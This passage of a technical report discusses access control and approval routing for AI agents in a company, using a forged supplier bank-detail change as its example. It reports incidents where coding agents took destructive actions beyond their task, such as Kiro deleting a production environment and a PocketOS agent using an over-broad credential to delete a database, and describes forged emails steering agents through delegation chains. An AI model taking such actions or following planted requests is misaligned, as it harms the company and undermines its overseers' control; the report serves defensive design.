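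The weakness is in D. Suppose an accounts manager with rights over the supplier database delegated to the mail agent months ago so that it could sort the inbox, and the mail agent may delegate to the invoice agent. A fraudster's email then reaches the invoice agent through a chain that starts with an authorised manager, although the manager never asked for any change. The delegation therefore has to be narrow. *Overlaying Governance* allows limits on which operations or resources a delegation covers, how long it lasts and how many times an agent may pass it on. If the manager's delegation covers only reading and sorting mail, the mail agent cannot pass on the right to change a supplier's account.

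Zhou and Zhang survey several credential designs that use cryptography to prevent anyone further along the chain from expanding a token's permissions. The invoice agent could give a helper agent a token for one supplier's record, and the helper could not turn it into one for every supplier's record.

A narrow token can still be out of date. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), also known as RFC 8693, is the internet standard for trading one token for another when one service calls the next. It describes the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tie the two tokens closely together, so cancelling the first generally doesn't cancel the second. If the clerk leaves the company at 10:00 and the invoice agent got a one-hour token at 9:55, the agent could go on acting for a former employee until 10:55 unless the database checks again. Short lifetimes limit the damage, and the standard's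 own example uses a token valid for one minute. Okta's *Agent-to-agent connections* describes a server that checks the rules at every request from one agent to another and issues a temporary token for the specific resource.

An agent may also keep running on someone else's authority after one person's is withdrawn. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. That is reasonable for an agent with many users. For a change to bank details, though, the database should check the chain behind that specific request, not just whether the agent has some valid chain.

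### Keeping the clerk and the agent distinct

The database can apply the formula only if the request identifies both the person who asked and the agent that is acting. Jones distinguishes impersonation from delegation. Under impersonation, the agent's token makes it indistinguishable from the clerk. The database checks the clerk's rights and cannot apply a separate grant for the agent, so the agent also gets the clerk's right to export the supplier list. If the agent uses only its own credentials, the database does not check the clerk's rights, and the agent can become a confused deputy.

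A delegation token carries both identities. In the standard's format, the main part of the token describes the clerk, and the "act" (actor) field names the invoice agent. Earlier agents can be listed in "act" fields nested inside the first. A database could use these fields to trace the clerk's request through the mail agent to the invoice agent.

However, the standard does not allow it to act on that knowledge. The recipient must base its decision only on the main part of the token and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only. If the procurement team wants to limit or refuse requests because the mail agent is in the chain, it therefore needs a rule on the server that issues the token, or an agreement with the other teams that goes beyond the standard.

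Red Hat's tokens follow the standard's nesting but reverse the roles, with the agent in the main part and the user inside "act". Its own policy engine accounts for this and evaluates every level. A database that interpreted the same token by the published standard would treat the agent as the party whose rights count and the user as the one doing the work. The two teams need to agree on what each field means, and testing a real token will reveal a disagreement faster than a meeting will.

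Several engineers are trying to fill the gaps. The standard doesn't define how to preserve and validate a chain over successive exchanges, and *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes six ways to do it. They differ partly in how much of the chain each recipient can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. Both documents are drafts, so a company that adopts either should expect to revise its work.

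### Requiring several approvers

An access system can check whether an approval exists more easily than it can determine who should have given it. In *Overlaying Governance*, a group delegation enters the permission graph only after a separate trusted check has counted the consents to it. The paper does not claim to provide a general way of counting within the access rules.

Procurement or the central identity team should run that separate check. If finance automation runs it, that team can record an approval that procurement never gave, and the database will accept it. The rule should also require one consent from a named role on each side, because a rule that only counts consents could be met by two from the same team.

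Finance automation consents in advance through the scope. A person in procurement approves a change of bank details, and that approval should expire. *Overlaying Governance* evaluates time limits during the access check, so a one-hour delegation stops working after an hour even if nobody deletes it. If procurement withdraws its approval sooner, a person or a program still has to delete the delegation before the agent uses it.

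### The Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, an outage hit Cost Explorer, the service that shows AWS customers what they are spending. Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* relays a 2026 Financial Times report in which four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, AWS's coding agent, make changes without human intervention. The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment in which the service ran, and the outage lasted thirteen hours and affected parts of mainland China.

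Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* relays AWS employees' statements that the company treats its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gives them the same permissions. The engineers involved did not need a second person's approval. *Problème IA ou humain ?*, from the French technology site Clubic, says this departed from AWS's usual procedure, but also that no rule requiring peer review for production access existed in December. The published accounts do not establish whether the second approval was a custom that nobody had written into the access system or a rule with an exception for the engineers' role.

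Amazon denies that the event was an AI failure. It attributes the interruption to user error, in the form of a misconfigured role, and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. Amazon says the interruption affected one of its 39 geographic regions, while Clubic says it affected two. Amazon also reports no customer inquiries about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

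The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Employees told the Financial Times that another of Amazon's AI tools had been involved in an earlier outage. Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error, but has since called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon's statements can both be true if the second incident affected nothing that AWS customers use. This fits Jacobs's account that Amazon denied any effect on customer-facing services.

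Whether the engineer or the agent was to blame matters less for access rules than it may seem, because both accounts describe an agent working with an engineer's overly broad permissions. In the formula, S equals R when an agent inherits all the requester's permissions, so the scope removes nothing and every mistake in the engineer's role carries over to the agent. A separate scope without permission to delete a production environment would have stopped the deletion even with the role misconfigured. A grant on the environment that required approval from the team running it would also have stopped the deletion, unless that team had approved it.

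By default, Kiro asks the engineer using it for authorisation, and users configure which actions it may take. This helps protect against unexpected actions by the agent, but it does not replace approval from the team that owns the system, because the consent comes from the requester's side and the production environment does not require it. If the access system does not enforce an approval rule, an agent or a hurried engineer can skip it, or a setting that somebody changed months earlier can bypass it.

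Amazon afterwards introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. The Stack notes that the company did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If the peer is a colleague on the engineer's own team, the review adds a second person's check but not another team's knowledge. Amazon has also not published whether the access system blocks unreviewed changes.

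A later episode at Amazon had a different cause. In March 2026, after outages on its retail site, Amazon said in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company also denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers. On that account, a person made the change, so limits on the agent's own access would not have prevented it. Amazon concedes that its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have, which is a fault in R.

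### Making the approval impossible to skip

For procurement, the access rule works only if the database refuses a new account number that has no approval, whoever sends it. A check inside the agent's harness is not enough, because another program with the right password can reach the database without going through the harness. Okta describes such a case at a company called PocketOS, where a coding agent found a long-lived credential with more authority than its task required and used it to delete a production database in seconds.

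The invoice agent should therefore never hold a credential that can write to the bank field. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a custodian keeps the credentials, checks the user's approval of a described operation, and carries out that operation itself. In the supplier example, procurement would run the custodian. The agent would submit the proposed change, and the custodian would make it only after finding a valid approval for that supplier and account number. Finance automation's administrators would also have to go through the custodian.

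The custodian will sometimes be down when a supplier needs to be paid. Procurement can keep an emergency credential for these outages, locked away so that two named people must act together to use it. Each use should alert both teams. If alerts come every week, staff are using the emergency route as the normal one.

Both teams can then try the rules on a test copy of the database. The agent attempts the five operations for the clerk, then for an auditor with read-only access. It attempts a bank-detail change with no approval, with an expired one, and with an approval for a different account number. Someone from finance automation attempts the same changes without the agent. The teams should repeat these tests whenever either side edits a policy, because a new allow statement in a shared AWS account can permit an operation that procurement had not allowed.

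## Recording who owns each agent and each system

Procurement's check on a new account number works only if the request reaches the person who calls suppliers. The approval router, the software that determines who must decide on a request, relies on ownership metadata, which are machine-readable records of the team and people responsible for each agent or system. If those records still list an employee who has left, the router will send the request to her and the supplier's payment will be delayed.

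### Two sets of records and what joins them

The router needs one set of records for agents and another for systems. Each request from the invoice agent contains identifiers for the agent and the system it is requesting to change, and the router uses them to find the two records. Each record identifies the team that owns the agent or system, and the company's staff directory lists that team's current members.

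Both identifiers have to come from a source that the agent can't alter. If the router reads the agent's name from the text of the request, a compromised mail agent can present itself as the invoice agent. The router should instead take the agent's identifier from the credential the agent logged in with. It should identify the target from the connection that the call will use, because an agent may describe the production database as the test copy.

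Ordinary names make poor identifiers. HashiCorp Vault requires an agent's display name to be unique only within one namespace, so a company with a namespace for each division can have two agents called "invoice agent". An agent can also have more than one identifier. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's identity system for agents, an agent may have a user account, separate from its agent identity, for services built for human users. The two can have different sponsors, but Microsoft recommends giving them the same sponsor in most cases and treating the identity's sponsor as the one primarily responsible. The router needs a record that both identifiers belong to one agent, or it will find no owner for some of the agent's requests.

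The table shows about the least that routing needs on the agent's side, with invented entries for the supplier example.

| Field | What it is for | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Match the credential in each request | agent-0417 and its user account |
| Owning team | Answers for how the agent behaves | Finance automation |
| Lead and deputy | Can explain the agent's behaviour or suspend it | The team's lead engineer and her deputy |
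| Purpose | Lets a reviewer notice when the agent does something else | Match invoices to orders, prepare payments, edit existing suppliers |
| Scope | Shows which limits are in force | Link to version 6 of the scope policy |
| Status | Lets the router reject requests from a suspended or retired agent | Admitted |
| Last confirmed | Shows when the team last checked the record | 14 September 2026 |

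The record on the system's side has to connect an operation to the people who can judge it.

| Field | What it is for | Supplier database |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Matches the target of the tool call | supplier-db-production |
| Tools that reach it | Connect a tool's name to the system it changes | Read supplier, change address, change bank details |
| Owning team | Decides on grants | Procurement systems |
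| Approver for each kind of change | Receives the request | Bank details: the supplier verification desk |
| Next in line | Decides when the approver is away | Head of procurement operations |
| Contact for blocking | Can cut off an agent at any hour | Procurement's on-call engineer |
| Last confirmed | Shows when the team last checked the record | 2 September 2026 |

The system record lists an approver for each kind of change. A company whose finance managers authorise bank-detail changes can name them as approvers for those changes and keep the procurement systems team as the system's owner.

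The agent record links to the scope policy instead of copying it, because a copy would be wrong after the next edit to the policy. The date when someone last confirmed the owner is also separate from the date of the last edit, which many products record automatically. Vault stores when a registration was last updated, but someone can update it by adding a policy to the agent's ceiling (the limit on what it may do for other people) without checking the owner's name.

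Whoever can edit these records can choose the approver. If the finance automation team can edit the supplier database's record, it can list one of its own engineers as the approver for bank details. Every later check will then send the request to the wrong team, even though the check is working as designed. Each team should therefore edit only its own records, and both teams should receive a notice when an approver changes.

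### What agent registries require

Microsoft Entra splits what most people would call ownership into two roles. An owner is a technical administrator who manages the agent's settings and credentials. A sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it, but has no technical control over it. Microsoft requires a sponsor when somebody creates an agent identity or a blueprint (the template for creating agent identities), while owners are always optional.

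These jobs don't correspond exactly to what this report calls the agent owner, which is a team. For the invoice agent, the owners in Microsoft's sense might be two engineers in finance automation. The sponsor might be the head of accounts, since Microsoft expects sponsors of published agents to typically come from the teams that use them. A router that treats the sponsor as the agent owner would send the head of accounts a question about why the agent is swapping digits. The company can avoid this by recording the owning team in a separate field.

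A mandatory sponsor field also doesn't guarantee that anyone chose the sponsor. If a user creates an agent through an application and names nobody, Entra makes that user the sponsor, who may well be a developer on a short contract. When a program creates the agent without a user, it must supply the sponsor, and a careless programmer could write the same person into every request. Entra would accept the agent in either case, so a company that wants sponsors to be chosen carefully has to review new ones itself.

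Groups can be sponsors but not owners. Making a group the sponsor helps when someone is on holiday or leaves, but it gives every member a sponsor's rights over the agent. Microsoft allows Microsoft 365 groups with hand-picked members and dynamic groups, whose membership follows a rule such as "everyone in accounts", but not security groups whose members an administrator picks by hand.

Dynamic groups keep up with staff changes, but Entra can take up to 24 hours to recognise someone as a sponsor after a change to the group's rule or the person's details, according to Microsoft's *Add and manage owners and sponsors for agent identities and blueprints*. Somebody who joins the accounts team on Monday morning may be unable to disable the invoice agent that afternoon. A company that relies on a dynamic group could add one or two individual sponsors who can act during the delay.

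Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what sponsors can do. According to one passage, they can only enable and disable agents. According to others, they can delete an agent but not re-enable one. All the passages include the power to disable an agent, which matters most in an emergency. A company can check whether sponsors can also re-enable or delete agents by trying both on a test agent.

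HashiCorp Vault requires less, only a display name and a link to an existing Vault identity. The owner and the description of the agent's purpose are optional. The owner field holds an identifier for a person or a team, so a company could enter the team's identifier from the staff directory. The company would have to enforce this itself, for example by having the script that registers agents reject an empty owner field or a team that does not exist.

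In April, AWS (2026) announced a preview of its Agent Registry, which has more human review. Administrators approve a record before other people can find it. Reviewers, called curators in AWS's *Curating the registry*, compare each record with the organisation's standards for security, compliance and metadata quality. Manual approval is the default, according to AWS's *ApprovalConfiguration*, but an administrator can have the registry approve every record automatically, which AWS suggests for development environments.

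The registry stores who published each entry, according to Techzine's *AWS launches Agent Registry for managing AI agents*. The publisher may no longer be responsible for the agent, or may be a platform team that uploads records for everyone. AWS's *Concepts and terminology* also describes an administrator, who owns the registry's infrastructure. Neither the publisher nor the administrator is necessarily the person procurement should call about a strange request. Since the registry supports custom schemas, a company can add the owning team to each record and tell its curators to reject records that don't name one.

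An approved record in AWS's registry also doesn't show that the agent may run. The statuses in AWS's *CreateRegistryRecord*, such as draft, pending approval, approved and deprecated, describe the record's progress through review. If finance automation suspends the invoice agent, its record can still be "approved". Deprecating the record prevents developers from finding the agent, but the agent may still hold working credentials. The router therefore needs a separate status, which it should get from the system that issues and revokes those credentials.

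### Registries for finding agents

Developers use a registry to find out what an agent does and how to call it, while approvers need to know who is responsible for the agent and whether it is still allowed to operate. AWS's registry partly serves both purposes. Its announcement emphasises natural-language search, and AWS's *GetRegistryRecord* lists record types that include two open protocols, A2A and MCP.

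A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol for agents to call each other. An agent that supports it publishes an agent card, a short file that describes its skills and gives its address. The card's provider field holds an organisation's name and web address. A customer choosing between two suppliers' agents can use that field, but inside a company every card would name the same organisation, so the field wouldn't show which team owns the agent.

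MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects agents to tools and data. Its public registry lists servers that offer such tools, each under a GitHub account or internet domain that the publisher has proved it controls. This makes it harder for a stranger to publish a server under a well-known company's name, but the registry doesn't record who can approve a change to the company's supplier database.

Both kinds of listing are still useful for ownership records because they give an agent or a tool server a stable name. A company can use that name as one of the identifiers in its own registry, where it also records the owning team, scope and status. It should not copy ownership from the public listing, because an outsider may have written it.

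### Records on the system's side

Most companies already have some ownership records for their systems, although they usually made them for another purpose.

Software teams often keep a code-owner file. On GitHub, this is a text file that matches paths in a project to people or teams. When somebody proposes a change to a file, GitHub requests a review from that file's owners. The change can be accepted without an owner's approval unless the project's rules require it.

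If several lines in the code-owner file match, the last one applies. A general line added at the bottom can therefore give one team the whole project, even if the older entries remain. If a line names a team that no longer exists, GitHub assigns no code owner, and a router that reads the file must treat this as a missing record, not permission to proceed. GitHub reads the file from the branch that will receive the change, so an agent can't replace the reviewers of its own proposal by editing the file in it. Once someone accepts the edit, the new owners apply to later changes, so the code-owner file should have a code owner too.

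A code-owner file covers changes to a program's code but not to its data. The engineers who own the supplier database's code are the right people to review a new column, but someone else should probably decide whether a supplier has changed banks.

A service catalogue covers whole services. Backstage, an open-source catalogue that began at Spotify, keeps a description file for each component, with a mandatory owner field that usually names a team. Its documentation describes the field as mainly for display and warns against using it to assign access in running systems. A company can still use the catalogue to find the procurement systems team if that team has agreed to receive approval requests and has named who will answer them. Being listed so that colleagues know whom to ask about an outage doesn't mean the team has agreed to this.

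Many IT departments also run a configuration management database (CMDB), which lists servers, applications and other components and how they connect. In ServiceNow, a widely used CMDB, an item can have an approval group for changes as well as a support group that fixes faults. This separation makes the CMDB the closest of the three to what a router needs. But IT departments set up approval groups for scheduled technical work, such as moving a database to a new server. The group may meet once a week, and its members may have no access to suppliers' verified telephone numbers.

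These sources will sometimes disagree. The catalogue might list the procurement systems team as the owner of the supplier database, while the CMDB lists a database administration team that keeps it running. Both entries can be right. The company should choose one source for each field in the system record, for example the catalogue for the owning team and a list kept by procurement for the approvers. It should also have the router report conflicts to a person. If the router uses whichever source responds first, the same request could go to different teams on different days.

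### Departures and reorganisations

Ownership records go out of date even when everyone filled them in correctly. Facebook had this problem with source-code files, data tables and software configurations well before it had agents. Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues write in *Ownership at Large* (2020) that the best owner of each asset changes as the company reorganises and people change jobs. They treat finding the owner as a problem of understanding programs, since the company wants whoever is best placed to understand, maintain and develop the asset, who may not be the person named in the record.

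A group can't be an owner in Entra, so an agent loses one of its technical administrators each time an owner leaves. Microsoft allows several owners for backup, and a sensible minimum is two people who don't usually take leave together. A program can also be an owner, which is useful for automatic maintenance, but if it is the only one, the owner field is filled without giving anyone a person to contact. If the last human owner has left, an Entra administrator with the right role has to appoint another.

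Microsoft advises companies to make sure somebody takes over when an agent's sponsor moves or leaves. The sponsor's line manager is the obvious successor, but the job may not pass to that person automatically. A company can check by making a test employee the sponsor of a test agent, putting the employee through the normal leaving process, and looking at the agent's record the next day. If the record still shows the old sponsor, the company needs to add a step to its leaving process that assigns a new one.

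Microsoft calls the user an agent reports to in the organisation's hierarchy the agent's manager, who need not be the line manager. Managers in this sense can request access for the agent's user account, but they can't modify or delete the agent. If an agent has a manager but no working sponsor or owner, someone can therefore ask for more access, but nobody in the business can switch the agent off.

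Passing sponsorship to a line manager also fills the field faster than it restores the knowledge. A department head who inherits thirty agents from a departing engineer may not know what any of them does. The registry could mark an inherited sponsorship as provisional for, say, thirty days. By then the new sponsor either confirms the agent's purpose or names somebody else, and otherwise the company disables the agent. (Finance automation should hear about this a week beforehand, or the first notice will be a pile of unpaid invoices.)

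Reorganisations cause errors that are harder to notice, because every name in the record may still belong to a current employee. Suppose the company splits its procurement systems team into a supplier data team and a purchasing team, and the purchasing team keeps the old name. The router will find a team with members on duty and send a bank-detail change to a purchasing analyst, who has no way to check it but may approve it to be helpful.

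A merger can remove the split between the two teams. If procurement systems becomes part of finance automation, the two records may still show different team names even though the same manager directs both. The router can detect some of these cases by comparing the people named in the records as well as the teams. When the lead on the agent's side is also the approver on the system's side, or manages that approver, the request should go to someone outside that line of management.

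Companies can use software to suggest owners when the records fail. Ahlgren and colleagues describe Ownesty, a system Facebook deployed to do this using large-scale data mining and machine learning. *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership* (2026) tests a newer approach, in which agents use a company's existing records to work out who owns a cloud resource. Of the owners that the system found and the researchers verified, code history supported 46 percent and staff directories supported 68 percent, with some owners supported by both. The system helped most with resources that had no recorded owner. It found at least 90 percent of the owners both for resources with rich records and for those to which none of its procedures for reading ownership signals applied.

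The test covered a single organisation and did not compare the results with owners declared in a CMDB, so it can't show whether the software is more accurate than a well-kept list. The 90 percent figure measures recall, the share of real owners that the software found, and software can have high recall while also naming people who own nothing. For an approval, a wrong name is worse than a blank, because a blank stops the request while the wrong person may approve it. The software might, for example, name the engineer who has edited the supplier database's code most often, even if he has never spoken to a supplier. A company can use inferred owners to find stale records and suggest corrections, but a suggested team should confirm that it accepts the job before the router sends it any requests.

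### Agents that outgrow their records

The invoice agent started by matching invoices to orders. Somebody later added a tool for editing addresses, then one for bank details, and next year it may answer suppliers' emails. Its record may still give its purpose as "matches invoices", which is what the people who gave it access agreed to. A reviewer who relies on that record will approve the agent based on what it used to do.

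Review rules can make this worse. InfoQ (2026) reports that in tests of the preview of AWS's registry, any update to a record returned it to draft, so the publisher had to submit it for approval again. Re-approval makes sense when an agent gains a new power. But if the finance automation team has to wait a week for approval after correcting a spelling mistake, it will stop updating the record. A company can require new approval only for changes to the purpose, scope or owning team, and accept other edits immediately.

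An automatic check is safer still, because it doesn't depend on anyone remembering the update. When finance automation releases a new version of the agent, the release software can compare the agent's tools with those listed in the scope policy and stop the release if any are missing from the policy. To catch new uses of existing tools, which this check would miss, someone in finance automation can compare a month of the agent's calls with its recorded purpose. For example, if a fifth of an invoice-matching agent's calls change supplier records, either its recorded purpose or the agent itself needs correcting.

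Agents can also remain enabled after they are no longer needed. If nobody has used an agent for three months, its sponsor has probably forgotten it, and it may still have access to the supplier database. The company can disable such agents after a fixed period and delete them later if nobody objects. In Entra, an owner can re-enable a disabled agent or restore a recently deleted one, so the company can reverse a mistake. Agents that run only at the end of the tax year need a longer period before they are disabled.

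### Agents that nobody registered

The records above help only with agents that somebody has registered. In Vault, an identity can exist without an agent record, in which case HashiCorp treats it as an ordinary client and applies none of the agent-specific controls. A team that skips registration therefore faces fewer restrictions than one that registers, although it should face more.

The system owner can correct this incentive. If procurement grants access only to identities with a complete registry record, an unregistered agent can't reach the supplier database under its own name, though it still can by using a clerk's password. Security staff may notice such an agent from its behaviour, such as reading two hundred records in a minute or being active at three in the morning. They can also look for programs that regularly call a language model but have no matching registry entry. Some registries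 now help with this search. For example, AWS's *agent-registry-control* includes automatic detection of resources.

When security staff first search for such agents, a short amnesty works better than heavy penalties, which will lead other teams to hide their agents more carefully. The team gets two weeks to name an owner and a purpose, and during that time the agent can read but not change anything.

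British financial firms have had a version of this problem. The Financial Conduct Authority's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision of firms, its contact with the industry and its AI testing programmes. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them, according to a summary in the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The regulator also found that some firms had no formal process to test and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

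These findings concern AI tools in general, not only agents. The publication also creates no new requirements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) points out, so it doesn't by itself oblige a firm to keep an agent registry. But firms remain responsible for the AI systems they develop, buy and deploy, and it is hard to see how a firm could show that it is meeting this responsibility for agents it hasn't listed.

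More specific expectations may follow. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for the identity, delegated authority and accountability of agents in finance. It also describes a Bank of England and FCA survey in which 80 percent of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The survey covers only the firms that took part, but it suggests that many firms would now be writing their registries after deploying agents.

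### Testing whether the records work

A registry with no empty fields can still send requests to the wrong people. The useful measure is the share of requests for which the router finds a current owner for the agent and a reachable approver for the system. Suppose 95 percent of agents have a current owner, 90 percent of systems have a current owning team, and 92 percent of those teams have an approver who can be reached. If the failures are independent, the share is

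0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 ≈ 0.79.

About one request in five fails to find both sides, although each figure alone looks respectable.

The overall success rate is close to 80 percent even if missing agent owners and problems on the system's side are not independent. The system's side succeeds for 82.8 percent of requests (0.90 × 0.92). If every request with a missing agent owner also has a problem on the system's side, the overall rate stays at 82.8 percent. If the two kinds of failure never coincide, it falls to 77.8 percent.

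Counting records instead of requests can cause a much larger error. Suppose one system without an owner receives 30 percent of all requests. At most 70 percent of requests then go to a system with an owner and, if the other two figures stay the same, at most 61 percent reach both owners (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.92). A company should calculate this share from a month of real requests and repair the records of its busiest systems first.

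The chance of finding every owner falls when a task touches several systems. If an agent needs approvals from three systems with separate owners, that chance is 0.95 × 0.828³, or about 54 percent. An agent that works across a whole company will run into gaps in the records that an agent confined to one database would not.

Raising any of the three original figures by five percentage points adds about four points to the total, so the company may as well start with the one that is easiest to raise. That is often the figure for reachable approvers, because naming a deputy and setting up a shared mailbox takes less work than finding out who owns a ten-year-old database.

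The inputs have to come from asking people. An auditor can draw a random sample of records, contact the person named in each, and ask whether they own the agent or system and what they would check before approving a change. It counts as a failure if the person thinks someone else now owns it, or if an approver for bank details doesn't know where to find the suppliers' verified telephone numbers.

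A small sample gives only a rough estimate. If 45 of 50 records are right, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. If 180 of 200 are right, the range narrows to between 85 and 93 percent. Fifty calls are enough to show whether many records are wrong, but not whether accuracy has improved by two percentage points since last quarter.

The teams can also test the whole path by sending a harmless request from a test agent, such as a change to an invented supplier's bank details, without warning the approver. They record who received it, how long it took to arrive, and whether that person had enough information to decide. The test is worth running soon after a reorganisation and once during the August holidays, when the deputy named in the record is most likely to be away too.

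## Sending each request to the right approver

Even with accurate ownership records, the router can send the clerk's request to the wrong person, because the usual approver may be off duty or may have requested the change. Someone also has to make sure that the database carries out the change the approver agreed to.

### From request to action in eight steps

The router should receive only calls that already pass the rules on scope, grant and the requester's rights, because nobody should spend time on a call that the database will refuse anyway. If a call needs an approval, the router and the software around it take these steps in order:

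1. Identify every system the action touches.
2. Look up each system's owner and its approver for this kind of change.
3. Remove anyone who asked for the action or belongs to the team that owns the agent.
4. Find out which of the remaining people are on duty.
5. Show them the request.
6. Record the decision, who made it, when, and what they checked.
7. Check, at the moment of the action, that the approval is still valid and the call still matches it.
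8. Carry out the action and use up the approval.

One tool call can affect several systems. Changing a bank account might also email the supplier and update a copy of the record in the payment software. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which describe what each tool may read, send and change. A router could use these to find the owner of every affected system, but if a contract omits the email, the router will miss the owner of the mail system. A tool can also gain a new effect without changing its name, so its contract needs to be reviewed whenever the tool changes.

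To exclude people with a conflict of interest, the router has to check the whole delegation chain. If an accounts manager sent a request to the mail agent, which passed it to the invoice agent, the manager can't approve the change either. The router should exclude these people before it consults the rota. Otherwise it may pick only the person at the top of the rota, find that she made the request, and report that nobody is available even though her colleague is.

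### ZenSearch's fallbacks

ZenSearch, a platform on which companies run agents, describes in *Approval Routing* how its router looks for an approver. The router first tries anyone named in the request, then the person on call in the team that owns the affected connector (a link to a system such as Salesforce) or collection of data. If it finds nobody, it tries the requester's manager, and finally the owners of the team that triggered the action.

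Only the on-call step is designed to reach the system owner, and the router can easily skip it. The step works only if the person on call is a ZenSearch member and the request includes the connector's or collection's identifier. If the agent leaves the identifier out, the decision goes to the requester's manager. ZenSearch refreshes the on-call shifts only once a day, so a swap agreed at noon may not reach the router until the next day.

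ZenSearch's *Human Approval* explains that the agent can name the approver the router tries first. An invoice agent misled by a forged letter could name the clerk. The published routing order has no step that excludes the requester or the agent's owners as approvers.

A less obvious problem is that each ownership mapping applies only to the team that configured it. If procurement records that it owns the supplier database, that doesn't affect requests from finance automation's agent unless finance automation enters the same mapping in its own settings. Finance automation can leave the mapping out or name another team, so the agent's owner decides who counts as the system's owner.

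ZenSearch also requests approval automatically when a company policy or the tool's risk level requires it, even if the agent doesn't ask. These requests skip the router and go to the admins and owners of the agent's team. A request can reach procurement only if the agent asks for approval, so a company that wants procurement to decide should also enforce that approval at the supplier database, and not rely on an instruction in the agent's prompt.

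### A request at 17:40

Suppose the clerk's request arrives at 17:40 on a Monday. Procurement's verification desk closed at 17:30 and reopens at 9:00. The payment run is on Tuesday night.

Under one fallback rule, the router passes the request to the clerk's manager, as ZenSearch would. The manager reads the supplier's letter, asks the clerk about it, and approves the change at 17:55. Under the other, the router holds the request and notifies the head of procurement operations, who is next in the database's record. She can refuse the change, but she can't verify it because the supplier's office has closed too. The desk rings the supplier the next morning and approves the change at 9:25.

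| | Pass to the clerk's manager | Hold and escalate within procurement |
|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | Monday, 17:55 | Tuesday, 9:25 |
| Delay | 15 minutes | 15 hours 45 minutes |
| Who in fact decides | The accounts team | The verification desk |
| Evidence | The letter and the clerk's word | A call to the number on file |
| Ready for Tuesday's payment run | Yes | Yes |

Getting a quick answer from the manager doesn't help here, because no payment will use the new number before Tuesday night. It would also leave approval entirely to the requester's side, and the manager has no better evidence than the clerk.

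The choice is harder if the request arrives at 17:40 on Tuesday. Holding it means accounts staff have to take the invoice out of that night's run and pay it by hand on Wednesday. Suppose this costs £80 in late fees and staff time, the invoice is for £20,000, the manager would approve any convincing forgery, and the company would never recover the money. Passing the request to the manager is then cheaper than holding it only if fewer than one such letter in 250 is forged (80 ÷ 20,000 = 0.4 percent). If the manager catches half the forgeries, the threshold is one in 125. Both figures leave out later payments to the same account, which strengthen the case for waiting.

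On a Friday, the hold would last until 9:25 on Monday, almost 64 hours. Procurement could put someone on call at weekends, which would remove the whole delay for requests the approver can settle from records alone, such as correcting a postcode. If the approver has to phone the supplier, weekend cover would help only if the supplier answers.

Some software already refuses a request that nobody answers. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security framework for agents, blocks the call and logs it when the time limit passes. ZenSearch ends the agent's run, usually after one business day, though the agent can set another deadline. Either way, the clerk needs to be told, or she will assume the change went through.

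### Asking somebody who is away

Published standards describe how to reach an approver who isn't at the screen where the request began. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) defines one known as CIBA. A service asks an identity provider to contact one person, and the provider returns a request number with an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example. The person logs in on another device, often a phone, and gives or refuses consent. If they consent, the service collects an access token and the request number stops working. The OpenID Foundation has a version for finance, for uses such as authorising a payment at a shop or fuel station.

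An approver in procurement could answer this way from home, but CIBA doesn't choose the approver, so the service must already know whom to ask. The message the approver sees is optional and short. It is meant to help them match the prompt on their phone to the request on the other screen, so it might be a random code with no account number. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, makes the message compulsory in its own profile and requires it to state a purpose in readable words. That is better, but "update supplier details" would meet that requirement without showing the new account number, which the approver would need to see.

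User-Managed Access suits an approver who may not answer right away. *User-Managed Access (UMA) 2.0 Grant for OAuth 2.0 Authorization* (Maler, Machulak and Richer, 2018) lets software use a "permission ticket" to request access at a different time from when the person who controls the data authorises it. Like CIBA, however, it ends with a token that gives access to a resource, so the company has to add its own check that the agent uses the token only for the approved change.

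### Code owners and missing owners

Software teams have more practice than most at routing agents' work to other teams. GitHub uses the code-owner file to route each pull request (a proposed set of code changes) once it is no longer a draft. If Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, wrote the change, the person who asked for it can approve it, but GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that this approval doesn't count towards the required number, so another reviewer must approve it too.

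This rule excludes the person who prompted the agent, but not her teammates. Even where a project requires approval from code owners, any one of them is enough, according to GitHub's *About code owners*. If finance automation and procurement both own a file, finance automation can approve its own agent's change. GitLab lets a company put the teams in separate sections and require approval from each. In an example in GitLab's *Advanced CODEOWNERS configuration*, one file needs three approvals, from a general group, the documentation team and the database team.

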